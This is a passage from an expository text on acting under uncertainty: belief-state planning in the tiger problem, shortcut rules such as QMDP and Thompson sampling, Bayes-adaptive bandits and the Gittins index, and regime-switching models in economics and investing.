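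In a case Derek Parfit made well known, ten miners are trapped together in one of two shafts, and floodwater is rising. The rescuers have enough sandbags to block one shaft. If they block the right one, all ten miners survive. If they block the wrong one, all ten drown, and if they block neither, one drowns. At even odds, blocking a shaft saves five miners on average, while blocking neither saves nine. The rescuers should block a shaft only if they are more than 90% sure that the miners are in it, the same threshold as for opening a door in the tiger problem.

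A good hedge makes information less valuable. If the rescuers could find out where the miners were, they would save ten instead of nine, so the information is worth one life. If they had to block one shaft or the other, it would be worth five lives on average. Likewise, the doctor should run a test to tell B from C only if its drawbacks come to less than 2 on the scale above. If drug A were not available and leaving the complaint untreated scored 0, the test would be worth up to 10.

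### Four shortcuts

Planning over beliefs is laborious, so designers often use a simpler rule instead. Four such rules are common, and the tiger problem shows how they differ.

An agent that acts as if the most likely state were the true one takes only actions that are best in some state. In the tiger problem, it therefore never listens, and when both states are equally likely it opens a door for an expected reward of −45.

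A *greedy* agent takes the action with the highest expected reward at the current stage. In the tiger problem, it listens until it is more than 90% sure where the tiger is, because listening is also the safest action.

Under *Thompson sampling*, the agent draws one state at random from its belief and acts as though that state were true. From an even belief, it too opens a door, for an expected reward of −45. *Knowledge is Reward* (Ambrogioni, 2021) states that such an agent can't learn to take actions that would never be optimal if the environment were known, such as asking a question or looking at a map. Thompson sampling works far better when the rewarding actions are also informative, as with slot machines whose payout rates are unknown.

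*Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments* (Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling, 1995) uses *QMDP* for problems too large to solve exactly. The designer first solves the underlying MDP, in which the agent sees the state, and records the value *Q*(*s*, *a*) of taking action *a* in state *s* and acting optimally from then on. The agent then averages these values, weighted by its belief, and picks the action with the highest average. This accounts for the agent's present uncertainty but assumes that all uncertainty will vanish after one stage. Sutton and Barto, in *Partial Observability*, note that a QMDP agent therefore can't act to gain information, though the method often works well.

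QMDP does well on the tiger problem. With a discount factor of 0.95, an agent that always knew where the tiger was would collect 10 at every stage, for a total of 200. Listening therefore scores −1 + 0.95 × 200 = 189, and opening the right-hand door scores 90 + 110*b*. The agent opens that door only when *b* is above 0.90, as the greedy agent does, and from an even belief both follow the best policy. But QMDP's score for listening doesn't include the value of the information gained. QMDP listens because listening has the smallest expected immediate loss, and it assumes the state will be known from the next stage on, whichever action the agent takes.

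If we add a fourth action, *wait*, which has a reward of 0 and gives no evidence, the best policy doesn't change, but QMDP scores waiting at 190 and listening at 189. It therefore waits, and since its belief stays the same, it waits forever. The greedy agent also waits forever, since the reward of 0 for waiting is better than the −1 for listening.

| Rule | Total reward in the tiger problem | Total reward with *wait* added |
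|---|---|---|
| Most likely state | −900 | −900 |
| Thompson sampling | −900 | −900 |
| Greedy | 19.4 | 0 |
| QMDP | 19.4 | 0 |
| Best policy | 19.4 | 19.4 |

(All totals start from an even belief with a discount factor of 0.95.)

Even without the extra action, how well the greedy rule and QMDP perform depends on the problem's parameters. If each roar is only 65% accurate, both open a door once one side leads by four roars, at a posterior of 0.92, but waiting for a lead of six does better.

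*Hindsight is Only 50/50* (Arora, Choudhury and Scherer, 2018) describes a less artificial failure. A drone starts in the middle of a three-by-three grid and has to find a car. Reaching the car earns a reward of 100, and each move carries a penalty of 1. The drone can also climb, see the whole grid and return to its cell, for a penalty of 2. The run ends once the penalties total more than 5. Climbing first always works, because every cell is within two moves of the centre, while a drone that searches cell by cell exceeds the limit before it has checked them all. A drone using QMDP never climbs, because QMDP values each action as if the car's location will be known afterwards, so climbing adds a penalty without any benefit.

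The greedy rule's failure is harder to notice when every option gives some reward. Hirling, Nicoletti and Celani (2025), in *Information-directed sampling for bandits*, study an agent that repeatedly chooses between two coins and earns 1 for each win. Suppose one coin is fair and the other wins either 70% or 30% of the time. An agent that gives the good version a probability of 0.40 expects the uncertain coin to win 46% of the time. A greedy agent therefore plays the fair coin, learns nothing about the uncertain one, and never switches. With a discount factor of 0.9, its expected discounted total is 5.00. It would get 5.29 if it played the uncertain coin until losses first outnumbered wins, then switched to the fair one. The uncertain coin is worth trying as long as the probability that it is good exceeds about 0.23, and with a discount factor of 0.99 that threshold falls to about 0.04. Hirling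 and colleagues find the same pattern across pairs of coins: the best policy picks the seemingly worse coin over a range of beliefs, and the range widens as the discount factor rises.

### Dual control

Listening for the tiger only provides information, but most actions affect both the world and the agent's knowledge. Kaelbling and colleagues observe that a robot that stops to ask for directions also arrives later, and one that keeps driving may crash and learn that it was in a dead end. A POMDP therefore has no separate category for information-gathering actions. The Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum developed a theory of this in 1960 and 1961, which he called *dual control* because a controller has to steer a system and investigate it with the same inputs.

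In one important class of problems the two jobs separate completely. Suppose that the state *x* is a number the controller wants to keep near 0. It moves according to *x*′ = *x* + *u* + noise, where *u* is the controller's push, and the controller sees *x* only through a noisy reading. All noise is normally distributed, and each stage costs (*x*′)² + *ru*², where *r* is the price of pushing. The posterior for *x* is then a normal distribution with a mean *m* and a variance *P*, and with one stage left the expected cost of a push is

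(*m* + *u*)² + *ru*² + *P* + noise variance.

The last two terms don't depend on *u*, so the best push is −*m*/(1 + *r*). If *m* = 4 and *r* = 1, the controller should push by −2 whether the variance is 1 or 100, just as it should if *x* were known to be 4.

The result also holds over many stages. The size of each push is known, so the controller can subtract its effect from the next reading, which is then equally informative whatever the push was. The variance follows a fixed schedule that no action can alter, so no action provides extra information. An engineer can therefore design the estimator (usually a Kalman filter, which tracks *m* and *P*) and the controller separately. This property, called *certainty equivalence*, holds for linear systems with known coefficients, quadratic costs and normally distributed noise. In the tiger problem, by contrast, acting on a point estimate loses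 900.

Certainty equivalence fails when the controller doesn't know how strongly its pushes act. Suppose a push *u* moves the state from *x* to *x*′ = *x* + *gu*, with no noise and a constant gain *g* that has mean 1 and variance 1. The state starts at 0, and the loss is the squared distance from 0 after the first stage plus the squared distance from 10 after the second. A controller that treats *g* as 1 does nothing and then pushes by 10, for an expected loss of 100. One that allows for its uncertainty about *g* does nothing and then pushes by 5, for an expected loss of 50. But a first push of 0.1 reveals *g* exactly, because the controller sees how far the state moves. That push has an expected loss of 0.02, and the controller can then reach 10 exactly.

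With noise, a small push reveals less about the gain than a larger one, so the controller has to weigh the damage from a larger push against the benefit of a more precise estimate. Ambrogioni says the computational burden of dual control limited its spread, since the controller has to plan over every belief it might reach.

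## What changes when the unknown is how the environment works?

When the unknown is how the environment works, an agent can see the state exactly and still not know what its next action will do. The hidden fact is a transition or reward probability, and it stays the same however long the agent acts. For example, a controller may not know how strongly its pushes act. A doctor sees whether each patient recovers but doesn't know a new drug's recovery rate, and a shopkeeper sees every sale but doesn't know how demand responds to price.

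### The Bayes-adaptive problem

The standard model for this case is the *Bayes-adaptive MDP*. Each of its states pairs the physical state, which the agent sees, with the agent's posterior over the unknown parameters. Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues call this pair a *hyper-state* in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015). Richard Bellman treated slot machines with unknown payout rates this way in 1956, J. J. Martin extended the approach to Markov chains with unknown transition probabilities in a 1967 book, and Michael Duff developed the Bayes-adaptive MDP in a 2002 doctoral thesis.

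With finitely many states, the posterior can be represented by a list of counts. Suppose a frog can see which pad it is on but doesn't know how often a jump succeeds, and thinks every success rate equally likely. This uniform prior corresponds to starting with counts of one success and one failure, and each jump adds one to the matching count. When the counts are α successes and β failures, the next jump succeeds with probability α/(α + β). After three successes and one failure, the counts are 4 and 2, so the probability is 0.67.

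If an action can lead to more than two states, the agent keeps a count φ(*s*, *a*, *s*′) for each. Writing *N* for the sum of those counts over all *s*′, the Bellman equation is

*V*(*s*, φ) = maxₐ [ *R*(*s*, *a*) + γ Σₛ′ (φ(*s*, *a*, *s*′) / *N*) *V*(*s*′, φ′) ],

where φ′ is φ with one added to the count for the transition that occurred. Because the value on the right depends on φ′, the agent takes account of what each action will teach it. It needs no separate bonus for exploring.

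The same problem is a POMDP whose state combines the physical state with the parameters. The agent observes the physical state and the reward but not the parameters, which never change. The prediction step of the belief update therefore does not change the parameters' probabilities; only Bayes' rule does.

A policy that solves this problem is *Bayes-optimal*. It has the highest expected reward under the agent's prior, counting the benefits of future learning. On average it gets no more reward than an agent that knew the parameters, because it may give up some reward to learn. For example, a driver on an unfamiliar track might brake early to find out how slippery it is.

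### One unknown machine

The simplest case has two slot machines and no physical state. One machine is known to win with probability *p*. The other has an unknown win rate with a uniform prior, so the agent expects it to win half the time. Each win is worth 1.

With one pull left, the unknown machine is worth trying only if *p* is below 0.50. With two pulls left, it may be worth trying even when it looks worse. If it wins, which has probability 0.50, its expected win rate rises to 2/3 and the agent plays it again. If it loses, its expected win rate falls to 1/3 and the agent switches. The expected number of wins is

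0.5 + 0.5 × 2/3 + 0.5*p* = 0.833 + 0.5*p*,

compared with 2*p* for playing the known machine twice. The two are equal at *p* = 0.556.

With three pulls left, the agent again switches for good after a first loss and collects 2*p* on average. After a first win, it plays the unknown machine again, and plays it a third time only if the second pull also wins. The expected payoff from those last two pulls is 2/3 + 2/3 × 3/4 + *p*/3, or 1.167 + *p*/3. The expected total for all three pulls is therefore 1.083 + 1.167*p*, which equals the 3*p* from always playing the known machine when *p* = 0.591.

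| Pulls left | Try the unknown machine if *p* is below |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.556 |
| 3 | 0.591 |
| 4 | 0.616 |
| 5 | 0.636 |

If the unknown machine is worth trying, the agent should try it first, because pulling the known machine gives it no new information, and the later it learns about the unknown one, the fewer pulls it has left to use that knowledge. If the pulls continue forever and the discount factor is 0.9, the break-even value rises to 0.703. At 0.99 it is 0.870, so a patient agent should choose a machine it expects to win 50% of the time over one it knows wins 86% of the time.

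### The Gittins index

The problem becomes much larger with several unknown machines, because a hyper-state includes a pair of counts for each one. After 100 pulls split between two machines, there are 176,851 possible sets of counts. With ten machines, there are about 5 × 10²¹. As *Learning the distribution with largest mean* (2017) notes, Bellman's dynamic programming gives an exact solution, but it is usually intractable.

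John Gittins and David Jones found a way around this in 1974. They assigned each machine a number, now called its *Gittins index*, which is the break-even value just calculated. It is the win rate at which a known machine would be equally attractive. The agent plays the machine with the highest index, updates that machine's counts and index, and repeats. Under the conditions below, this policy is Bayes-optimal. *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* (2015) stresses the saving in computation, since each index depends only on its own machine's counts.

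Ghavamzadeh and colleagues give the formula

*G* = max over τ of E[ Σ γᵗ*r*ₜ ] / E[ Σ γᵗ ],

where τ is a rule for when to stop playing the machine and both sums run over the pulls before it stops. The index is thus the best reward per unit of discounted time that the machine can offer. With a uniform prior and a discount factor of 0.9, the rule "play until the first loss" gives 1.73/2.56 = 0.68. The best rule forgives a loss that follows two wins, and gives 0.703.

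A machine's Gittins index is higher when its record is better, and also when its win rate is more uncertain. At a discount factor of 0.99, a machine with two wins and one loss has an expected win rate of 0.60 and an index of 0.827. An untested machine has an expected win rate of 0.50 but an index of 0.870, so the agent should play the untested one. A machine with one win and one loss also has an expected win rate of 0.50, but its index is 0.784 because its win rate is less uncertain than the untested machine's.

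Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, describe the general method as comparing each uncertain option with an equivalent certain one. They illustrate it with the economist Martin Weitzman's problem of *Pandora's box*, in which an agent pays to open boxes and keeps the contents of one. Suppose the agent already has an open box worth 10 and can open either of two others for 1 each. The first contains 14 with probability 1/2, the second contains 18 with probability 1/5, and otherwise each is empty.

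An agent that looks one step ahead opens the first box, because this improves its expected result by 1, compared with 0.6 for the second. A box's index is how good the box in hand would have to be to make opening that box pointless. The index is 12 for the first box and 13 for the second, so the agent should open the second first, and open the other only if it finds nothing. This order gives an expected result of 11.4, and the reverse gives 11.3. The gap is small here but can be arbitrarily large in other examples.

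The theorem requires that the machines are independent, that discounting is geometric, and that a machine doesn't change while the agent isn't playing it. Playing one machine then only delays the others. If one machine wins 70% of the time exactly when another wins 30%, each loss on the first raises the estimated chance of winning on the second, and an index calculated for one machine alone can't reflect this. Most Bayes-adaptive MDPs also fail the conditions, because an action changes the physical state and therefore which options remain. Scully and Terenin accept that the index is exactly optimal only in a limited set of problems, but report that policies built on it often do well outside that set.

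### Stopping before learning the truth

A Bayes-optimal agent may never find out which machine is better. Suppose the known machine wins 60% of the time and the discount factor is 0.9. The untested machine's index is 0.703, so the agent tries it. If the first pull loses, the index falls to 0.500 and the agent switches to the known machine. Pulling the known machine gives no evidence about the other, so the agent's belief stays the same and it never switches back. When the unknown machine is better, this happens after the first pull in one in five games. With a discount factor of 0.99, one initial loss isn't enough to make the agent switch, but two are, which happens in about 5% of those games.

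The agent makes no mistake in these games, given what it knows. After one loss, the chance that the unknown machine's win rate exceeds 60% is only 16%, and finding out whether it does would, on average, lose more reward than it gains.

In 1974 the economist Michael Rothschild described a seller who chooses repeatedly from a finite set of prices and may settle on the wrong one. In *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters* (1988), Easley and Kiefer proved that, under general conditions, the agent's beliefs converge, but not always to the truth. Whether complete learning is optimal depends on the problem.

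A seller who can charge any price in a range still has this problem. Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, consider a seller with two possible demand models. Under one, a customer buys at price *x* with probability 1.4 − 0.9*x*, and under the other with probability 0.8 − 0.3*x*. At a price of 1, the probability is 0.5 under both models, so the seller learns nothing about which model is correct from a sale or a refusal.

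Suppose the seller gives the second model a probability of 2/3 and always charges the price with the highest expected revenue from the next customer. That price is

(1.4 − 0.6 × 2/3) / (2 × (0.9 − 0.6 × 2/3)) = 1,

so the seller charges it forever and never learns. The revenue is 0.50 per customer, when a seller who knew the model would earn 0.544 or 0.533. A seller who starts with a different belief can also drift toward this trap.

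In Harrison and colleagues' model, a seller who ignores the value of learning gets stuck at an uninformative price. They show that two small changes to the pricing rule prevent this and keep the expected loss, compared with a seller who knows the demand model, below a fixed limit however many customers arrive. They also cite Andrew McLennan's 1984 result that, for some pairs of demand models, even a seller who plans ahead and prices optimally, discounting future profits, can converge to the uninformative price.

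### Two models of the economy

In many problems, some evidence arrives whatever the agent does. In *Benefits from U.S. Monetary Policy Experimentation*, Cogley, Colacito and Sargent (2005) measured how much deliberate experimentation adds in such a case. Their policymaker sets planned inflation each quarter and is unsure which of two models describes the US economy. In the first, which they associate with Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow, higher planned inflation lowers unemployment. In the second, Robert Lucas's, only unexpected inflation affects unemployment, so planned inflation has no effect on it. Both models fitted the data from 1948 to 1963 almost equally well.

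The policymaker wants unemployment near its natural rate and low inflation, but puts a weight of only 0.1 on inflation. If it is certain of Lucas's model, it should plan for zero inflation. If it is certain of the Samuelson–Solow model, it should raise inflation when unemployment is high. When the policymaker is unsure which model is right, Cogley and colleagues found that a probability of 0.2 on the Samuelson–Solow model was enough to make policy start to look Keynesian, while a probability of 0.2 on Lucas's model changed policy much less.

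A one-stage simplification shows why. Suppose that planned inflation *v* lowers an unemployment gap *u* by 0.276*v* if the Samuelson–Solow model is true, which has probability α, and by nothing otherwise. Minimising the expected squared gap plus 0.1*v*² gives

*v* = 0.276α*u* / (0.076α + 0.1).

At α = 0.2 the best response is 31% of its full size, and at α = 0.8 it is 88%. If Lucas's model is true, the extra inflation does little harm by the policymaker's own standards, so a modest chance of reducing unemployment justifies it. If the policymaker put more weight on inflation, policy would follow the probability more closely.

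Cogley and colleagues isolated the value of experimentation by comparing two policymakers. One plans with the full Bellman equation, which accounts for how its choices affect what it learns. The other chooses each quarter as if its current probability would never change, but still updates that probability by Bayes' rule. Their expected total rewards differ by at most about 0.000025, while the totals range from roughly −0.005 to −0.035.

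The experimenting policymaker learns faster. The table gives the median number of quarters before the probability comes within 0.01 of the truth when unemployment starts at its natural rate.

| True model | Starting probability of Samuelson–Solow | With deliberate experiment | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samuelson–Solow | 0.01 | 247 | 267 |
| Samuelson–Solow | 0.50 | 39 | 45 |
| Lucas | 0.50 | 87 | 93 |
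| Lucas | 0.99 | 97 | 107 |

Deliberate experiments add little because random shocks to inflation already help to tell the models apart. A policymaker who leans toward Samuelson and Solow's model also varies inflation for ordinary reasons, which provides more evidence. One who is nearly sure of Lucas's model keeps inflation near zero and can learn only from the shocks. If that belief is wrong, correcting it takes more than 60 years, even with deliberate experiments.

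In the study, the policymaker knows both models' coefficients exactly and one of the models is true, which makes learning faster. Cogley and colleagues acknowledge that broader doubts would make the problem much harder. They also found that the gain from experimenting rises when the weight on inflation goes from 0.1 to 1, because the ordinary policy then varies inflation less. The gain falls when the weight is raised to 16.

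### Planning without listing every belief

The second policymaker's method is a common shortcut. The planner averages the possible environments, weighting each by its current probability, solves the average as an ordinary MDP, acts, updates the belief and solves again. *EUBRL* (2025), a paper on Bayesian reinforcement learning (learning to act from rewards), calls the averaged problem the *mean MDP*. With the slot machines, a planner using this method never tries the unknown machine if *p* is above 0.50.

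Designers often give agents a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states. A bonus that rewards surprise can keep an agent watching something that is merely random. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025) prove in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that bonuses based on how much the agent expects to learn about the environment's parameters shrink to zero once the agent is sure enough of them.

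Other planners keep the full problem and sample from it. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (Guez, Silver and Dayan, 2012) introduced BAMCP, a form of Monte Carlo tree search that simulates thousands of futures before each action. Each simulation draws one complete environment from the current posterior and plays through it. The planner records the average reward that followed each action at each simulated history and concentrates later simulations on the more promising actions.

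The planner gets the right averages without applying Bayes' rule inside a simulation, because grouping the simulations by outcome updates the belief. Suppose it draws 1,000 win rates for the unknown slot machine from the uniform prior and simulates one pull with each. About 500 of these pulls win. Higher win rates produce more wins, so the rates behind the winning pulls average about 2/3, which is the posterior mean after a win.

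In BAMCP's simulations, unlike in Thompson sampling, the agent doesn't know which environment the planner drew and chooses each action from the history alone. With enough simulations, BAMCP's choices converge to the Bayes-optimal policy. With up to about a second of planning per move, it collected an average total reward of 32.7 on a ten-by-ten grid, compared with 21.8 for the next-best method tested. On a maze, it collected 965, compared with 818.

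Recent work applies the same framework to harder settings. *VariBASed* (2026) trains a neural network to represent the belief and combines it with planning by simulation, to shift computing from training to choosing actions. The network's belief is an approximation and can fail. *Meta-RL with Bayesian Linear Task Models* (2025) reports that variational inference, the usual way of training such networks, often fails to distinguish tasks, and it uses Bayesian linear models instead. In *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026), the agent's goal is to satisfy a rule, such as visiting one place and then another while always avoiding a third, rather than to maximize total reward. It seeks the policy most likely to satisfy the rule in an environment with unknown transitions.

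### A short list of possible environments

An agent may know that its environment is one of a few candidates without knowing which one. *RL for Latent MDPs* (Kwon, Efroni and colleagues, 2021) studies this case, with an MDP drawn at random from *M* possibilities at the start of each episode. The agent always sees the state but not which MDP was drawn. Its belief is a list of *M* probabilities, one for each MDP, which it updates by Bayes' rule after each new state and reward.

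Finding the exact best policy is still PSPACE-hard, so no known fast method works in every case. The time needed for approximate planning grows exponentially with the number of candidate models, *M*, but only linearly with the number of states. An agent that reacts only to the current state can be sure of at least 1/*M* of the best achievable reward if it chooses its policy well.

All this assumes that the agent knows what the candidates are. Kwon and colleagues prove that if the agent must learn them from experience, without being told which one it faced in each episode, some problems require on the order of (*SA*)ᴹ episodes, where *S*, *A* and *M* are the numbers of states, actions and candidates. With ten states and five actions, this is about 125,000 episodes for three candidates and more than 300 million for five. The bound holds even when every action has a deterministic effect.

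The number of episodes becomes manageable if the candidates behave differently enough for the agent to tell them apart within an episode. In *Near-Optimal Learning and Planning in Separated Latent MDPs*, Chen, Daskalakis and colleagues (2024) determine almost exactly how long an episode must be for efficient learning when the candidates are separated. They also give a planning algorithm that assumes only that the candidates are separable under the best policy. Its running time grows somewhat faster than any polynomial, and they show that, under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, no method can do much better.

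### Partial observability from limited training

An agent that can see everything around it may still not know which environment it is in. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme et al., 2021) gives the example of a robot zookeeper that must find the otters in zoos it has never visited. It can look through the windows of the enclosures, which works 95% of the time, or read a hand-drawn map that shows exactly where the otters are. In the training zoos it can learn to read every map correctly, so standard training teaches it to rely on the map. If it reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, it would do better to look through the windows.

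The map fully determines where the otters are, but the robot doesn't know how to read every map, so the location is hidden from it. This problem is called an *epistemic POMDP*. Each episode takes place in a single environment, drawn from the posterior over environments that are consistent with the training data. Ghosh and colleagues, who introduced the term, prove that a policy's expected reward in this POMDP equals its expected reward in the new environment, provided that the true environment was drawn from the agent's prior.

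In one simple test, an agent had to label a picture, lost 1 point for each wrong guess and kept guessing until it was right. A standard algorithm learned to give one fixed label for each picture, so when it misread a new picture, it repeated the same wrong answer indefinitely. Agents that guessed at random after a first mistake, or worked through the labels by elimination, performed just as well in training and better on new pictures.

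Suppose an agent assigns three labels probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, with a discount factor of 0.95. If it always repeats the most likely label, its expected loss is 10, because half the time it is wrong forever. If it tries the labels in order of probability, its expected loss is 0.69. Like listening for the tiger, trying several labels helps only when the agent doesn't know which environment it is in, since the best policy in each environment gives the right label at once.

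Ghosh and colleagues also built LEEP, an algorithm that trains several policies together to approximately solve the epistemic POMDP. It did better than standard training on unseen levels of several video games. Their setting differs from most Bayesian reinforcement learning because the agent has just one test episode, which leaves little time to benefit from exploring. *Reflect-then-Plan* (2025) applies similar reasoning to agents that learn from a fixed dataset. The data leave some of the environment's behaviour uncertain, so the agent keeps a posterior over the possibilities and updates it while it acts.

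## What changes when the regime can switch?

In the Bayes-adaptive problems the hidden fact never changes, so an early observation counts as much as a recent one. When the regime can switch, the agent has to give old evidence less weight.

### The switching filter

Change the tiger problem so that the tiger crosses to the other door with probability *h* before each roar. The agent then needs both steps of the belief update. Before it hears the roar, it predicts

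predicted *b* = *b*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *b*)*h*,

and then it applies Bayes' rule as before. The prediction multiplies the belief's distance from 0.50 by 1 − 2*h*. With *h* = 0.2, a belief of 0.85 falls to 0.71 before the next roar. With *h* = 0.5 it falls to 0.50, and everything heard so far is worthless.

Each new roar on the same side raises the belief, and each prediction step lowers it. The prediction step lowers a more confident belief by more, so at some level the two effects cancel. With *h* = 0.2 that level is 0.950, because the prediction step lowers the belief to 0.770 and another matching roar brings it back. An agent that starts from an even belief never gets past this level, however long the run of matching roars.

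| Roars in a row on the left | *h* = 0 | *h* = 0.05 | *h* = 0.2 | *h* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.850 |
| 2 | 0.970 | 0.961 | 0.933 | 0.883 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 0.984 | 0.947 | 0.885 |
| 5 | 0.9998 | 0.989 | 0.950 | 0.885 |
| ceiling | 1 | 0.989 | 0.950 | 0.885 |

With *h* = 0.4, the ceiling on the belief is below the 0.90 needed to open a door with one action left. The agent should not open a door with more actions left either, because below 0.90 opening earns less than listening now and also resets the belief to 0.50, the worst belief to continue from. The agent should therefore listen forever, and the same holds for any *h* between about 0.36 and 0.5.

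When the tiger can switch sides, the order of the roars matters. If it stays put, two roars on the left and one on the right give a 0.85 probability that it is on the left, in any order. If it has a 0.2 chance of switching between roars (*h* = 0.2), right-left-left gives 0.90 and left-left-right gives 0.36. The agent therefore needs the current belief to choose its action, because the difference in roar counts is no longer enough.

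The same update is often written in log odds, *y* = log(*b*/(1 − *b*)), because evidence then adds up. In the form given in *Optimal models of decision-making in dynamic environments* (2018),

new *y* = log(likelihood ratio) + log[ ((1 − *h*)e^*y* + *h*) / (*h*e^*y* + 1 − *h*) ].

The second term equals the old *y* when *h* = 0, and is closer to zero than the old *y* when *h* is between 0 and 0.5. If the evidence arrives continuously, switching pulls *y* towards zero at a rate of 2*h* sinh(*y*). This pull is about 23 times as strong when the agent is 98% sure (*y* = 4) as when it is 73% sure (*y* = 1). With a fixed rate of forgetting, it would be only four times as strong. So the right rate of forgetting depends on how reliable the signals are as well as on how often the regime switches, as *Rats optimally accumulate and discount evidence in a dynamic environment* (2017) also finds.

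An agent that doesn't know *h* can treat it as another hidden variable. While the agent only listens, two successive roars come from the same side 72% of the time if *h* is 0.05 and 55% of the time if it is 0.4, so frequent reversals are evidence of frequent switching. *Evidence accumulation and change rate inference in dynamic environments* (2016) derives an ideal observer that infers the switching rates and the current state together.

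### Inferring a recession

Hamilton (1989), in *A New Approach to the Economic Analysis of Nonstationary Time Series*, applied a filter of this kind to the growth of US output after the Second World War. His model has two regimes, each with its own average growth rate, and each quarter the analyst observes the current regime's average plus noise.

*A Check on the Robustness of Hamilton's Markov Switching Model Approach* (Boldin, 1996) lists Hamilton's estimates of average quarterly growth as 1.16% in one regime and −0.36% in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.77. The growing regime lasts into the next quarter with probability 0.905 and the shrinking one with probability 0.755. The table is for an analyst who initially puts the probability of a recession at 5%. For simplicity, it leaves out the part of the model that carries shocks over from one quarter to the next.

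| Growth in the quarter | Probability of recession before seeing it | After seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5% | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| −0.5% | 0.49 | 0.91 |
| +1.0% | 0.69 | 0.33 |

Before seeing a quarter's figure, the analyst can never be more than 75.5% sure that the quarter belongs to a recession, because even if the previous quarter certainly did, the recession may have ended. The posterior, which takes the figure into account, has no such limit here, since a large enough fall in output would be overwhelming evidence. But forecasts depend on the probability before the figure is seen. After the second bad quarter, the analyst is 91% sure that the economy is in recession but still expects growth of about 0.1% in the next quarter.

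The analyst also has to estimate the growth rates and switching probabilities. Each quarter, the denominator of Bayes' rule is the probability the model gave to the growth that occurred, so the analyst can choose the parameters that make the whole series most likely. Hamilton (2016), in *Macroeconomic Regimes and Regime Shifts*, reports that a simple version fitted this way, without using official recession dates, agrees closely with the dates set by the National Bureau of Economic Research, whose committee dates US recessions. According to Econbrowser, an economics blog that publishes the resulting recession index, a single quarter's growth is usually not much use for the inference, so the blog waits for one more quarter of data before publishing each figure. Hamilton judges the index's unrevised record since 2005 to be excellent.

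Hamilton's original estimates are more fragile. Boldin could reproduce them on revised data only by using the same sample period and a particular starting point for the search. Two other sets of parameters fitted better, and in both the low-growth regime usually lasted a single quarter. When he extended the sample by two years, Hamilton's solution was no longer even a local optimum. A model with three regimes was more robust. The filter computes the right posterior for the regimes in the model, but the data may not determine what those regimes are.

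### Portfolios that follow the regime

An investor's best action is a set of proportions, so it can vary smoothly with the posterior. Ang and Bekaert (2002), in *International Asset Allocation With Regime Shifts*, estimated two regimes in US and British share prices. The normal regime lasts just over four years on average. The bear regime lasts about seven months, and in it the monthly volatility of US shares roughly doubles, from 3.8% to 7.5%. Here are the best holdings for a fairly cautious US investor who can also hold or borrow cash:

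| Regime | US shares | British shares | Cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 86% | 42% | −28% |
| Bear | 28% | 10% | 62% |

These investors know which regime they are in. An investor who has only a posterior should hold an amount in between, but that amount does not change in proportion to the probability. A standard approximation makes the holding of a risky asset proportional to its expected excess return divided by its variance. If the expected return is the same in both regimes, as in the model behind this table, the variance is the average of the two regimes' variances, weighted by their probabilities for next month. The holding therefore falls fastest when the bear regime is still unlikely. For US shares alone, a 10% probability of the bear regime cuts the holding to 77% of its normal size, a 50% probability to 41%, and certainty to 26%.

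An investor who can choose only among countries' shares loses little by ignoring regimes. With US, British and German shares and a one-year horizon, Ang and Bekaert put the loss at 0.05 to 0.14 cents per dollar invested. If the investor can also move into cash, the loss rises to 1.04 to 1.16 cents. They point out that an investor who is unsure of the regime would stay closer to the portfolio that ignores regimes.

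Guidolin and Timmermann (2005), in *Strategic Asset Allocation and Consumption Decisions under Multivariate Regime Switching*, dropped the assumption that the investor sees the regime and had the investor infer it each month from returns on large shares, small shares and bonds. They found four regimes in data from 1954 to 1999. The table shows the best share of wealth to hold in stocks for an investor who starts in a known regime and cannot change the portfolio later.

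| Starting regime | Average stay | Stocks at the shortest horizon | Stocks at long horizons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | 2 months | almost none | at most 35% |
| Slow growth | 7 months | 100% | about two thirds |
| Bull market | 8 months | 100% | about 70% |
| Recovery | 3 months | 100% | about 70% |

In a crash, an investor with a longer horizon should hold more stocks, because the crash will probably end soon. In the other three regimes, a longer horizon means holding fewer stocks, because conditions are likely to get worse. The usual advice that long-term investors should hold more stocks is therefore right in only one of the four regimes. For an investor who is unsure of the regime, the effect of a longer horizon depends on the probability of each one. As the horizon lengthens from a few months, the stock holding moves in one direction if all four regimes are equally likely, and in the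 opposite direction if the probabilities match how often each regime occurs.

Learning makes a long horizon riskier. A good month makes the investor more confident of being in a good regime, which raises the returns they expect in later months, and a bad month does the opposite. The variance of two-month returns is therefore more than twice that of one-month returns, which makes stocks less attractive to long-term investors.

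The investment horizon has almost no effect on Ang and Bekaert's portfolios but matters more in Guidolin and Timmermann's. Much of the difference comes from how often the investor can trade, because an investor who can react to the next change in the posterior has less need to prepare for it now. Ang and Bekaert's investor rebalances every month. When Guidolin and Timmermann also allow monthly rebalancing, the best stock holding is close to 100% in the three better regimes whatever the horizon, and a ten-year investor in a crash holds no stocks.

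Assuming their regime model is true, Guidolin and Timmermann estimate that ignoring regimes loses an investor up to 3% a year over short horizons and about 1.3% a year over ten years. In a test from 1980 to 1999 that used only past data for each decision, the regime model did best at horizons of one and ten years, while a simpler model based on dividend yields did slightly better at one month. From 2000 to 2003, the regime model did somewhat worse than its rivals at the one-year horizon because it kept about 70% in stocks.

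### Raising an alarm

In *quickest change detection*, the only decision is when to declare that the regime has changed. For example, a plant operator watches for a fault that may begin at any time and then persists until someone acts. Stopping a healthy plant is a false alarm, but every period in which a fault goes unnoticed adds to the damage. The Soviet mathematician Albert Shiryaev solved the basic form of this problem in the early 1960s.

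If a fault begins with probability *h* in each period, the probability *p* that one has begun rises to *p* + (1 − *p*)*h* before each reading, and Bayes' rule then updates it using the reading. The best policy is to raise the alarm as soon as *p* crosses a fixed level. There is only one level, unlike in the buyer's problem, because the operator can never conclude that no fault will come. Ross's manager faces the same kind of deterioration but can also inspect.

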